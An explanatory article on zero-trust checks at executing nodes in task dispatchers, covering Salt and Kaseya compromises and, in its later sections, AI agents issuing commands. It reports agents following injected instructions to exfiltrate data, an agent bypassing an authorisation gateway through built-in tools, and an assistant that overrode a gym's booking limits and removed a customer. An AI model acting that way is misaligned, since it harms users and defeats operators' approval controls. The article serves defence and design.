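# Zero-trust verification in distributed task dispatch: how executing nodes check replay, payload and approval for themselves

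## What does a task dispatcher do, and what does a node take on trust?

A task dispatcher is a service that receives requests for work and sends commands to the machines that run them. Organisations use dispatchers to install software on thousands of servers at once, to run a website's slow jobs in the background and, more recently, to let AI agents act on computers other than the one they run on. The machine or process that carries out a command is called the executing node. A node usually obeys any command that arrives over its connection to the dispatcher. Under zero-trust verification, the node first checks for itself that the command is fresh, that nobody has altered it, and that someone entitled to approve it did so.

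### From request to effect

Suppose an AI agent looks after a company's servers and a disk is filling up. The agent, called the requester, asks the dispatcher to have one of the servers, node-7, delete the backups in /srv/backup that are older than 30 days. Nobody can undo this deletion, so the company requires a human operator to approve it first. The dispatcher waits for the operator's approval and then addresses a command to node-7, which sits in a queue until node-7 collects it. Up to this point, the system has only passed messages. Node-7 then runs the command with whatever rights its own process has on that machine, deletes the files, and reports the result.

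Salt, an open-source tool for configuring fleets of servers, follows this path closely. In the design Salt Project documents, an administrator types a command into a client program, which sends a request to a central server, the master. According to Salt Project's *Salt system architecture*, the master then publishes the job on a message bus, a channel to which many machines, called "minions", listen. The job comes with a target, a pattern that selects minions. Each minion that matches the target runs the job and sends back the result. For example, a single command with the target `*` installs a text editor on every minion the master has.

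In Celery, a job queue for Python programs, clients (programs that submit tasks, such as web servers) send messages to a broker, a separate service that holds the queue. Worker processes fetch the messages and run the tasks. According to Celery's *Security* guide, a task by default has the same permissions as the worker that runs it and the same network access as the worker's machine. Anyone who can get a message into the queue can therefore use the worker's permissions. The guide adds that securing the broker achieves nothing if a client will pass on arbitrary messages.

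In an AI agent gateway, the requester may share a machine with the dispatcher. OpenClaw, a system for running AI agents, has a gateway that receives messages, runs the model and routes the model's tool calls, and a node host that executes commands on another computer. The node host applies approval rules from its own database, so it can check commands locally. By default, however, the rules grant full access without requiring anyone's approval, and an owner who wants narrower access has to change them.

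### What the connection seems to promise

A node usually recognises its dispatcher through an authenticated connection, in which the two use cryptographic keys to establish who is at the other end. From then on, the node treats everything that arrives over the connection as coming from the dispatcher. Software on the node also tends to assume that the command is new, that it is what the requester asked for, and that somebody permitted it. Developers seldom write these assumptions down, and they show up as checks missing from the code. Celery's guide is unusual in stating one of them: by default, workers trust that nobody has tampered with the data they get from the broker.

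To see what a connection can and cannot support, it helps to know the three cryptographic tools from which engineers build such guarantees.

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same message always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two messages that share a hash. Administrators detect altered files by storing each file's hash and later comparing it with a newly computed one. But computing a hash requires no secret, so an attacker who rewrites a command in transit can compute the new version's hash and send it with the command.

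A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key *k*, which sender and receiver share. The sender computes a tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) from the message *m* and sends both. The receiver recomputes the tag and compares it with the one sent. Without *k*, nobody can produce a matching tag for an altered message. But the receiver could also have made the tag, so a MAC cannot show an outsider which of the two wrote the message. If a hundred nodes share one key with the dispatcher, any one of them can forge commands to the other ninety-nine.

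A digital signature uses a pair of keys instead. The signer keeps a private key secret and uses it to sign a message *m* by computing *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). Anyone with the matching public key can run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) to check whether the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. A node that stores only the public key can check commands but cannot forge them. Celery has an option for clients to sign their task messages and for workers to refuse any message without a valid signature.

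Authentication establishes who sent a message. Integrity means that the message has not changed since that sender produced it. Authorisation is the decision to allow this sender's specific request. A policy or a person makes that decision, and a signature can only convey it. Node-7 can verify that a command came unchanged from the dispatcher and still have no evidence that any operator agreed to the deletion.

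Checking identity and permissions correctly can still fail to stop an attack. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "hijacked authorised agent" on a supercomputing cluster, an AI agent that follows instructions an attacker has planted in the data it reads while it still holds its user's genuine credentials. Authentication succeeds because the credentials are valid, and authorisation succeeds because the user has the permissions.

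### Why it proves none of the three

The most common form of authenticated connection is TLS, which also protects web browsing. *RFC 9421*, a standard for signing individual web messages, starts from the fact that TLS guarantees integrity and authenticity over only one connection. A command that passes through a gateway crosses at least two. Even if each connection is secure, the gateway handles the command unencrypted and can change it. Node-7's connection ends at the dispatcher, so it does not cover the agent or the operator on the other side.

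Salt can test all three inferences because its masters and minions have long authenticated each other. In O'Reilly's *Chapter 1. Introduction*, the opening of an older Salt handbook, an administrator accepts each new minion by hand, and the two sides exchange keys and encrypt what follows. According to the chapter, all later security depends on that first setup and on the "sustained security of the master". Salt Project's *Salt security advisory release* (2022) nevertheless lists three flaws, one counter to each inference, and rates each 7.5 out of 10 for severity.

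Salt minions could not tell a new job from a repeat, so an attacker on the network could resend old jobs that the master had issued, and the minions would run them. For replies from the master's file server, the fix was a nonce, a value accepted only once, which the minion sends with its request and the master returns under its signature. Salt Project's *Salt 3004.1 Release Notes* also list job replays as fixed, but the advisory does not describe how.

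An attacker could replace Salt's "pillar" data, the passwords, keys and settings that the master sends to individual minions. The master encrypted this data for the receiving minion, which kept it private, but did not sign it, so the minion had no way to verify who wrote it. After the fix, the master includes the minion's identifier in each response and signs the whole response.

The permissions flaw could be exploited without attacking the network. Salt allows one master to command others, and an administrator can limit which commands each user may issue through it. When a user with these limits sent a command to minions under a subordinate master, the top master could end up with an empty list of valid targets and treat it as valid. The user could then send their permitted commands to any minion under that subordinate master. The minion accepted these commands because they came through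 the proper chain of masters, and it did not repeat the check that the top master had got wrong.

These bugs show that each inference can fail even when authentication between master and minion is in place. They were all in one product, and Salt Project fixed them, so they don't measure how often dispatchers fail.

A task can run more than once without an attacker, even when the broker and client are both honest. If a Celery worker does not acknowledge a task within a set period, called the visibility timeout, the queue delivers the task to another worker, which executes it. This prevents work from being lost when a worker crashes. But a task scheduled to start after the timeout expires can run repeatedly in a loop.

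### Zero trust

The security principle of zero trust addresses this kind of misplaced confidence by requiring a system to check every request before granting it, wherever it comes from. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-207, is the standard account. It defines zero trust as a collection of concepts "designed to minimize uncertainty in enforcing accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that its owner regards as already compromised. "Least privilege" means that a requester gets only the rights that the task requires.

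In the NIST model that Rose and colleagues describe, a policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a separate policy enforcement point in front of the resource lets the request through or blocks it. The decision point consists of a policy engine, which evaluates the rules, and a policy administrator, which sends the resulting orders. Rose and colleagues compare the arrangement to an airport, where passengers pass the security checkpoint once and everyone in the boarding area beyond it is treated as trusted. The boarding area is an implicit trust zone, and it should be as small as possible because the checkpoint can't control what happens there. They therefore recommend moving the decision and enforcement points closer to the resource.

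If only the dispatcher checks the operator's approval, then the queue, the network and the software that hands the command to node-7's operating system are all inside the trusted zone, like the boarding area in the airport example. A check on node-7 immediately before the deletion shrinks that zone almost to nothing. Rose and colleagues do not always go this far. They reject the assumption that one successful login makes all later requests equally valid, but one of their basic tenets is that access is granted per session, and it allows the requester to have been evaluated "sometime recently". A node that verifies every command applies a stricter version of that tenet.

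Rose and colleagues trace the idea of zero trust to "black core", a strategy of the US Defense Information Systems Agency and the Department of Defense that shifted attention from the edge of the network to the security of individual transactions. In 2004 the work of the Jericho Forum publicised "de-perimeterisation", the argument that a location inside the company network is a poor reason for trust and that a single fixed defence is weak protection for a large network. John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" while at the research firm Forrester. These efforts were driven by concern about lateral movement, in which an intruder who gets past the firewall can move freely from machine to machine.

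A zero-trust system must still trust some things. A node that verifies a signature trusts the public key, the program that does the verifying, and whoever installed them. Rose and colleagues write that uncertainty "cannot be eliminated", and their list of threats begins with the decision machinery. An administrator who can edit the policy engine's rules can make unapproved changes or mistakes, and a compromised policy administrator could open resources that should stay closed. They therefore want organisations to monitor these components and log every change to their configuration. Li and colleagues state that their defence assumes attackers may hijack agents but do not obtain the signing keys of the verifying service or the cluster's "administrative trust anchors".

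Zero trust moves trust out of the network and into a few places that somebody has chosen and can guard. An executing node's trust root is one such place. It is a public key or policy that the node holds independently of the dispatcher and checks everything else against. Salt's 3004.1 release notes, for example, instruct administrators to copy the master's public key onto each minion in advance, and the advisory recommends the same step against an attacker who impersonates the master. That key lets a minion recognise the master but not check who approved a job. To check an approval, node-7 would need a different root, such as the operator's public key, stored where the dispatcher cannot replace it.

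### Four ways the deletion can go wrong

The operator reads and approves the agent's request, which covers data older than 30 days in /srv/backup on node-7. After that, a fault or an intruder in the dispatcher can cause the wrong outcome in at least four ways, and node-7's authenticated connection would not reveal any of them.

The number 30 can become 3. Node-7 then receives a command that looks ordinary and deletes nearly a month of backups that the operator meant to keep. This is a failure of integrity, and a bug in the code that rewrites the request as a command may be enough to cause it.

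A replay is the resending of a once-valid command to make it run again. If the command is replayed unchanged a month later, every backup that was too recent to delete the first time will have passed the 30-day mark. If the job that makes new backups has broken down since the first run, the second run deletes the company's last copies.

The command can go to node-8, where a directory with the same name may hold records that the company must keep for years. The operator's approval was real but was for another machine. Node-8 can notice the error only if the signed data names the "audience", the node or service for which a command or approval is valid. Salt's repaired pillar responses do this by including the minion's identifier.

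In another case, nobody approved the deletion. The agent requested it, and the dispatcher sent the command without waiting for the operator, perhaps because a setting was wrong or someone had taken control of the dispatcher. The command is new, contains the value 30, and reaches the right machine. Node-7 can tell it from an approved command only if the approval travels with the command in a form the dispatcher could not have forged.

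## Why should the node check instead of trusting the dispatcher?

In each of these four failures, node-7 is the last machine that could stop the deletion. An intruder can take over the dispatcher, a bug upstream can change a number, or a dispatcher that works correctly can act on a misleading request. An upstream check also covers the command only as it stood at that moment. If the dispatcher confirms the approval at noon, the command could still be changed in the queue at one o'clock. So node-7 should run its own check to decide whether the deletion goes ahead, even if the dispatcher has already checked the command.

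The argument also requires an approval that the dispatcher could not have forged. Node-7 compares the command with the approval, and if both come from the dispatcher, an intruder there can supply a matching pair. Three papers from the 1970s and 1980s support parts of this argument, and attacks on real dispatchers show how much depends on the approval being unforgeable.

### The end-to-end argument

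Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that a designer can implement some computer network functions, such as error checking, completely and correctly "only with the knowledge and help of the application standing at the end points".

Saltzer and colleagues' main example is copying a file from computer A to computer B. The disk can return wrong data, the software can make a mistake while copying, the network can change or repeat a packet, and either computer can crash. A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of these problems. They have B read the finished file back from its disk, compute a checksum (a short value derived from the data) and send it to A. A then compares it with the original's checksum, which catches damage from any stage.

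"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a real failure at MIT, where gateways between local networks verified a checksum on every hop and programmers assumed the network was reliable. The checksums protected data on the links but not inside the gateways. One faulty gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data between its buffers. This corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings. A dispatcher that changes 30 to 3 between two secure connections fails in the same way.

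Saltzer and colleagues apply this reasoning to repeated messages too. A network can discard duplicate packets, but if an application times out and sends its request again, the network handles it as a new message, and only the receiving application can recognise the repeat.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" supports checking at the endpoints, but it is mostly about faults rather than intruders, and it calls the argument a guideline, "not an absolute rule". It also requires care in identifying the endpoints. For the deletion, they are the operator and the process on node-7 that removes the files, so a check in node-7's network software would come too early. A file transfer that fails its final check can be repeated, but a deletion can't be undone, so node-7 has to check before it acts.

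### Complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists complete mediation among its eight principles for protecting information on shared computers: "every access to every object must be checked for authority". The principle applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. In a dispatch system, this includes the code that resends a job after a worker crashes and the script an administrator runs by hand during an outage. If these send commands without going through the dispatcher's approval step, a check in that step does not cover them.

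Saltzer and Schroeder are also sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If someone withdraws a permission, the system has to find and update every remembered result. A queued command carries such a result. The operator may cancel the deletion after learning that the newest backups are damaged, while the result of the dispatcher's earlier check is still in the queue.

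The principle of complete mediation does not specify where the check should be. A gateway that examined every command would satisfy it if commands could reach nodes no other way, but that is hard to prove in a large system. A check in the process that performs the deletion covers every route into that process, although it does not protect against an intruder who already controls node-7.

Separation of privilege, another of the eight principles, supports the premise about independent evidence. Saltzer and Schroeder prefer a lock that needs two keys, as on a bank's safe-deposit box, because different people can hold the keys, so no single breach of trust opens the lock. If the dispatcher can send commands but only the operator can sign approvals, the deletion needs both a command from the dispatcher and an approval signed by the operator.

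### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a program that is neither buggy nor malicious can misuse its permissions. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler had permission to write to its own directory to record usage statistics. That directory also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

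According to Hardy, the compiler had authority both from the user who ran it and from its own permission to write in that directory, and it could not indicate which it was using. Similarly, a dispatcher is allowed to send commands to every server in the company, but it does so at the request of agents that don't have that right. If an agent's request bypasses the approval step, node-7 still receives the command from a dispatcher that is entitled to send commands.

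A check at the node can still fail if it tests the wrong party's permission. Tymshare's operating system was the last point where the write could be stopped, but it let the write through because it checked the compiler's permission instead of the user's. To avoid the same error, Node-7 has to check whether the operator approved this deletion, not only whether the dispatcher may delete backups.

Hardy's remedy was a capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file and would not have had one for the billing file. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that capability systems and access control systems are fundamentally different, and gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused-deputy attacks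 for programs. A signed approval that names one exact deletion borrows from Hardy's idea by tying the permission to the thing permitted. But Hardy wanted to eliminate separate authority checks, and node-7 still has to make one.

### What happened when attackers took over dispatchers

The Salt flaws of 2022 let attackers misuse jobs and data in transit. Two flaws found by the security firm F-Secure and made public in 2020 were worse, because they gave attackers control of the master itself. According to the firm's advisory, *SaltStack authorization bypass*, the master did not require authentication for some internal functions. Anyone who could reach it over the network could queue jobs for the minions or obtain the secret key that authorises administrative commands. This gave an attacker root access, meaning unrestricted control, on the master and every minion connected to it.

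F-Secure found more than 6,000 Salt masters exposed to the internet, and SecurityWeek noted that one master may control hundreds of servers. The number of servers attackers reached is unclear. SaltStack, the company behind Salt, confirmed in *Active Salt CVE Update for CVE-2020-11651 and CVE-2020-11652* (2020) that intruders had entered some unpatched systems after the fix came out. Tenable's *CVE-2020-11651, CVE-2020-11652* (2020) reported breaches at two open-source projects.

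The ransomware attack on Kaseya VSA in July 2021 also went through the dispatcher. IT firms use VSA to manage their clients' computers. The attackers exploited VSA servers that Kaseya's customers ran themselves, and the managed computers accepted ransomware that looked like a software update from their usual server. Kaseya counted fewer than 60 direct customers among the victims, but many of these were IT firms, and the attack reached as many as 1,500 businesses through them.

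In the Salt case, the intruder's jobs came from the minions' own master, so verifying their origin would not have helped. The minions would have rejected those jobs if they had required an operator's signature, made with a key kept away from the master. The same requirement on Kaseya's managed computers would have blocked the false update unless someone with a key had approved it.

Much of the damage would still have happened with node-side checks, though. A Salt intruder would still have had root on the master and could have read every file there. Salt minions also take settings and files from the master, so the signature would have had to cover those as well as the command. F-Secure recommended the simpler measures of installing the patch and blocking access to the master from the wider internet. SaltStack wrote that users who followed basic security practice were not affected. These cases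 show that taking over one dispatcher can expose hundreds of machines, but there may be easier ways to prevent that than node-side signatures.

### BOINC and the key kept off the server

BOINC runs research projects on volunteers' computers. *V-BOINC* (2013) put its active users at 900,000. A project's server sends programs to the volunteers' machines, so they have good reason to worry about what happens if someone breaks into that server.

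On the BOINC platform, a volunteer's machine accepts a program only if its files carry the project's signature. *BOINC* (2019) recommends keeping the private key on a physically secure computer that is never connected to a network. Project staff carry new files to that computer, for example on a USB drive, and sign them there. An intruder on the project's server then can't sign malware, so volunteers' machines will reject it.

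A project can lose this protection if it keeps its private signing key on a server for convenience, because an intruder on that server can then sign programs too. *A BOINC based, citizen-science project for pixel Spectral Energy Distribution fitting* (2013) describes a project that signed its software with a certificate generated on its primary server, and calls the security of its servers "very important" for that reason.

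Even with the key offline, the signature covers only the program, not the whole job. *Increasing GP Computing Power via Volunteer Computing* (2008) explains that each BOINC job names a program, its input files and its command-line arguments, but describes signing only for applications. If only applications are signed, node-7 would accept a signed deletion program even if someone had changed its argument from 30 to 3. The signature protects even less if the signed program is a command interpreter, because its arguments can be any command.

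BOINC's signature does not show that anyone approved a particular run or that the program is safe, and it does not stop the same job from running twice. *V-BOINC* points out that volunteers still have to trust projects not to send malicious software. V-BOINC therefore runs the project's software inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the software from the volunteer's files.

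### How far one compromise reaches

Suppose the company has 200 servers, and an intruder takes over the dispatcher just after the operator has approved two deletions but before either has run. The table shows what the intruder can do under three designs, assuming each approval names one exact command and one server, and nodes accept it only once.

| Design | What the intruder can run | What the nodes can still reject |
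|---|---|---|
| Nodes trust the dispatcher | Any command on all 200 servers | Commands from strangers outside the connection |
| Nodes verify signatures, but the dispatcher holds the signing key | Any command on all 200 servers, with a valid signature | Commands altered in the queue or on the network |
| Nodes verify approvals signed outside the dispatcher | The two approved deletions, once each | Any new, altered or redirected command |

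The second design helps against an intruder who reaches only the queue, but it adds almost no protection against one who controls the dispatcher, because that intruder can make the dispatcher sign anything. Storing the key in tamper-proof hardware stops the intruder from copying it, but they can still use it for as long as the break-in lasts.

Software distribution has run into the same problem. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute, a security training college, recommended signing software with a key kept far from the download server, rather than publishing only a hash there. But a signature also fails if the attackers get the key. *Dofoil*, a case record by CNCF TAG Security, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's security group, describes an attack on the file-sharing program MediaGet. The attackers broke into its update server and seem to have obtained its signing key as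 well. They used a signed malicious version to target more than 400,000 PCs.

A node must also check whose key made a signature. CNCF TAG Security's *Keydnap* describes an attack on Transmission, another file-sharing program. An intruder on its download server replaced the program with a malicious copy, signed with a genuine certificate that belonged to someone unconnected with the project. A check only that the signature was valid would have accepted the copy. Node-7's trust root must therefore name the people who may approve its deletions.

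*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a format for such approvals and makes the same distinction between the second and third designs. If the service that collects approvals also holds the approvers' keys, it "can fabricate outright". If the approvers keep their own keys, a compromised service can block or delay approvals but can't forge a signature.

The service could still deceive an approver by showing them a different action from the one they are signing. If it controls the directory of approvers, it can also register its own key under an approver's name. Schrock therefore requires the organisation to control the directory, or another party to confirm each new entry. The third design also makes the operator's key a more valuable target, because anyone who steals it can approve anything the operator can. Requiring signatures from two people reduces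 that risk.

Schrock ranks systems by where they enforce an approval:

- "Strong" enforcement means that the system performing the action verifies the approval and refuses to act without it. Only someone who controls that system can get around the check.
- "Standard" enforcement puts the check in middleware, software that sits between the agent and the credentials needed to act. This protects against an agent's mistakes, but whoever controls the middleware's code can bypass it.
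- "Basic" systems keep receipts for later audit and do not block anything.

Schrock bases this ranking on reasoning about who can bypass each check, not on measured attacks. Schrock works for the company developing the format. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, hosts the document as an individual draft but has not endorsed it. A separate draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), addresses a related problem with access tokens that pass through several services. It lets the recipient verify earlier steps without relying solely on whoever issued the latest token.

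### Objections to checking at the node

Mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates, keeps strangers out but doesn't protect node-7 from a compromised dispatcher. Had every exposed Salt master accepted connections only from known machines, most of the internet could not have reached the flaw. But an intruder who controls the dispatcher uses the same connection as the operator, and TLS protects the intruder's commands just as well as the operator's. Mutual TLS might be enough if the operator gave each command to node-7 over a direct connection, but a dispatcher with a queue exists to make that unnecessary.

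A stronger argument for a single gateway is that security staff can inspect one program more thoroughly than checks spread over 200 servers. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "economy of mechanism" likewise calls for a design small enough to examine line by line. But they also advise against mechanisms that every user depends on, because a mistake in one can harm everybody. An organisation can follow both pieces of advice by putting the complicated rules in the gateway and a small verifier on each node. The gateway can reject bad requests early, much as Saltzer and colleagues keep some error checking in the network to save retries, but node-7 should not treat the gateway's decision as final for deletions and other dangerous commands.

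Node-7 lacks the information to judge the request itself. It can't tell whether another copy of the backups exists or whether a court has ordered the company to keep them. That is a good reason to leave the decision to the operator and the company's policy system. Node-7 only has to verify that they made the decision and that it covers this exact command. It also has more reliable information than the dispatcher about some things, such as its own identity and which commands it has already run.

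The difficulty returns when the policy can change between approval and execution. In Schrock's procedure, the verifier evaluates its current policy again and compares it with the version the approver signed. If the current policy is unavailable, the result is "indeterminate", and Schrock warns against executing blindly. Refusing to act when a check cannot be completed is called failing closed. It keeps the backups safe, but an outage in the policy system can then stop urgent work on every node.

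Finally, somebody has to install 200 verifiers and update all of them when an operator gets a new key. These are public keys, so the extra copies do not make forgery easier. The software is also harder to get right, because every verifier must reach the same answer from the same data. Schrock reports that verifiers in JavaScript, Python and Go agree on the published tests, but all three come from one repository and so are not independent. A separately written Rust version passed 164 tests from an older, smaller set in July 2026. The newest procedure, for checking approvals before execution, has only one reference verifier.

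If the dispatcher keeps its own check, a node's verifier that wrongly accepts a command usually leaves the company no worse off than having no verifier. But a verifier is extra code that reads outside data, so a flaw in it can give an attacker a new way in, and a verifier that wrongly refuses commands can halt legitimate work. These risks are easier to justify for deleting backups than for resizing images. Schrock recommends asking people to sign only for rare, high-risk actions.

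## What changes when an AI system issues the tasks?

The case for checking commands at the node is the same whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent requested the deletion. But when an agent makes the request, the sender's identity is weaker evidence that node-7 should carry it out. A nightly script sends the same command every time, so once an administrator has read the script and given it a credential, that credential is fair evidence that the command is the intended one. An agent composes each command anew from whatever text it has just read, so the same credential can accompany a sensible command or a disastrous one.

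### Why a valid identity settles less

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text, and has no dependable way to tell them apart. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, planting instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested five models by hiding an instruction to send data to an outside address in the middle of a harmless log. The log ranged from about 500 to 48,000 tokens (short words or parts of words). DeepSeek V4 Pro refused the instruction in the shortest log but tried to follow it in all three longer ones. Two other models tried to follow it at every length. An agent can therefore pass a test on a short text and still be vulnerable to the same attack in ordinary work.

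An agent can also produce the wrong command when no attacker is involved. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber-security agencies from five countries, points out that identical prompts can lead to different actions, partly because models choose their output with some randomness. An instruction such as "free some space on node-7" only loosely determines the command the agent will write, so the operator has to approve the command itself.

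Sometimes an agent does what its user asked in a way the user never agreed to. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent meets the stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user meant.

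In all of these cases, authentication correctly identifies the sender as the user's own agent. Node-7 must also check whether someone entitled to authorise this exact action did so.

The identity of the people instructing an agent still matters. Kodathala examined 11 cases from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had access to email, chat, files and a command line. Kodathala classed seven of the cases as failures of identity or authorisation, including agents that took orders from people who did not own them. Checking who gave those orders would have helped, but checking the agent's credentials would not.

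Messages between agents need the same suspicion, because a message from inside the system is not necessarily authorised. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that one compromised agent can cause failures across a whole system by spreading incorrect information and exploiting other agents' trust.

Approval checks protect only the machines that enforce them. If node-7 requires a signed approval and node-8 does not, an agent can still delete the files on node-8. Checks on the company's servers also do not protect servers that belong to someone else.

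### AI as requester, dispatcher or approver

In the running example, the AI only requests tasks. Ordinary software dispatches the command, and a person approves it. Node-7 can rely on the operator's signed approval and treat whatever the agent sends as a proposal. The agent may have its own signing key, which helps record which agent asked for what, but it must not be able to copy or use the operator's key. If the agent runs on the operator's laptop and the signing program never asks for confirmation, the agent can sign its own approvals with the operator's key.

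The agent must also have no other way into node-7, such as an administrator's password. Kodathala connected two agent programs to a gateway that was supposed to authorise their actions, but left their built-in command-line, file and web tools switched on. The model used those tools to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway.

An AI dispatcher has more influence over what gets run. The operator might tell it to keep every disk below 80 per cent full and let it choose which commands to send, to which servers and when. Node-7 then can't assume that a command matches what the operator meant. It can rely on its own record of what it has already run and on the operator's signature, provided that the signature covers the final command and names node-7. The dispatcher therefore has to write the command before the operator signs it.

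An AI dispatcher needs a key to connect to the nodes, and giving it one is safe if the nodes treat the connection only as a delivery route. The dispatcher must not have access to the operator's private key or be able to change a node's trust root. The second restriction is easy to miss because many dispatchers also install software and settings on the machines they command. If a dispatcher can replace the operator's public key on a node with its own, it can approve its own commands.

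Even without access to either key, the dispatcher can withhold approved commands or send them in a harmful order. Suppose the operator has approved copying node-7's backups to node-9 and then deleting the originals. Each command is valid, but running the deletion first loses the data. Kodathala acknowledges the general problem that individually permitted actions can combine into an outcome nobody wanted.

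When an AI reviewer approves a command, node-7 can verify that the reviewer's key signed it, but the signature records only a model's output. Text that misled the requesting agent may mislead the reviewer too. The node can still rely on limits that a person set beforehand. For example, its policy might accept the AI reviewer's signature for clearing temporary files but require the operator's signature for deleting backups. The reviewer must not have access to the operator's key or the key that protects this policy, and the requesting agent must not have access to the reviewer's key. It is safer for ordinary software to hold the reviewer's key and sign only the command under review, so that the model never handles the key.

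The agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. But agents built on one model are less independent than people, and they may all make the same mistake after reading the same planted text. The three roles are no longer separate if one AI system holds the keys for all of them, because node-7 would then be checking that system's request against the same system's approval.

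### Three designs for limiting a misled agent

In 2026, researchers proposed several zero-trust designs for agents. Three of them intervene at different points, but none fully covers what node-7 must verify about the exact action.

Li and colleagues, whose work on supercomputers introduced the "hijacked authorised agent", assume that some agents will be hijacked and focus on detecting this quickly. The attacker they consider can plant text in shared files or compromise an agent's tools, but does not control the operating system, the job scheduler or the verifier. Their system, AEGIS, gives each agent a profile of what its task requires: the files it may open, the network addresses it may contact, the tools it may run and the amount of data it may send. A monitor on each machine records the agent's calls to the operating system and sends a signed summary to a central verifier every second.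 If the agent has gone outside its profile, the verifier can slow the job, cut off its access to files, suspend it or end it.

AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack that Li and colleagues built, in three trials of each on one machine. Detection took a median of about half a second, by which time the agents had sent out 50 to 519 bytes. AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions. On recordings of the same attacks, strict sandboxing caught two of the four. But when Li and colleagues removed any one of four specialised checks, exactly one attack got through, which suggests that the defence depends on someone having anticipated each kind of attack.

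Half a second is quick enough to interrupt the theft of a large dataset but may be too slow to stop an irreversible deletion. Li and colleagues state that AEGIS does not prevent the first step of an attack, so node-7 would still need to check a task before executing it.

Kodathala's aiAuthZ decides whether to allow each tool call before it runs, using a gateway on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. Each message that a person sends to the agent carries a MAC covering the sender's identifier, the session, a hash of the message, a nonce and the time. The gateway rejects messages that fall outside a 300-second window or reuse a nonce. To use a tool, the agent must quote the identifier of the latest verified message. The gateway then applies rules about what the sender of that message may do, with which files, web addresses or recipients, and how often. If an attacker plants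 text claiming that the owner has agreed, the text does not affect the decision.

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios, running each scenario five times and counting it as a failure if the model attempted the dangerous action even once. The 14 models that completed the test refused in three to eight of the scenarios. The gateway blocked every attempt because, as Kodathala acknowledges, the rules barred the simulated user from the tools involved.

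A more informative comparison used nine scenarios. The full design blocked all nine, while a version without the identity check blocked four. In the other five, an impostor requested something the owner was allowed to do, so rules based only on the action could not distinguish the impostor from the owner. Kodathala wrote both versions, and nobody else appears to have repeated the comparison.

In a simulated bank from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, the gateway also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100 to 80 per cent for both models tested. It blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. It also blocked seven calls that would have served the attacker, though neither model had let an attack succeed without the gateway.

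The larger gap for node-7 is that aiAuthZ checks what a person is allowed to do, but not whether that person approved this particular action. Suppose the operator, who is allowed to delete backups, asks the agent to summarise a log that contains a planted instruction to delete them. If the agent follows that instruction, its request carries the operator's authority, and only the general rules on files and arguments could stop it. The gateway also holds every user's MAC key, so an intruder there could forge a message from any user. Node-7 would therefore have to trust the gateway much as it once trusted the dispatcher.

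*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) addresses credentials that remain valid after the circumstances in which they were issued have changed. Suppose the operator gives a task to a maintenance agent, which passes part of it to a cleaning agent, which sends requests to node-7. An attacker then hijacks the maintenance agent. The cleaning agent's credential has not expired, so node-7 would accept its requests if it checked only that credential.

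The model separates the authority that an agent received from the authority it may use now. *D* is the set of operations delegated to the agent, which can never exceed what any earlier link in the chain allowed. *E*(*t*) is the set it may use at time *t*:

*E*(*t*) = *D* ∩ *K*(*t*) ∩ *C*(*t*)

Here *K*(*t*) is what the policy allows given the reported condition of the agent and of the relevant agents above it. *C*(*t*) is what the policy allows on this branch of the work, which may be in normal, restricted or "jail" mode. The symbol ∩ means that an operation must be in all three sets, so no report about an agent's condition can add to *D*.

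If the cleaning agent's *D* is {list, delete}, both operations are available under normal conditions. Once a monitor reports the maintenance agent as compromised, a policy can reduce *E*(*t*) to {list} without anyone revoking a credential. Restrictions can also apply upwards: if the cleaning agent reads a malicious file, the policy can restrict the part of the maintenance agent's work that depends on it, without affecting unrelated work. Under this model, a missing or out-of-date required report blocks the operation.

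Khan and Syed offer formal properties and worked examples but no experiments. Their guarantees depend on an outside monitor noticing the compromise and on someone having decided which agents matter to which operations. The design also makes node-7 less self-sufficient. It can verify the operator's signature with a stored public key, but it can't tell from a signature whether an agent further up the chain has recently been hijacked. To know that, it needs up-to-date reports from a service it trusts, and an outage of that service would block deletions.

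### What official guidance recommends

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by agencies including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency, recommends "centralised policy decision points for each action", because a system that checks permissions only at start-up leaves a stale "allow" decision for an attacker to exploit. In one hypothetical scenario, an attacker takes over a scheduling component in a customer-support system. Because the agent keeps using its stored permissions, the attacker reaches account functions that should have required a fresh check each time.

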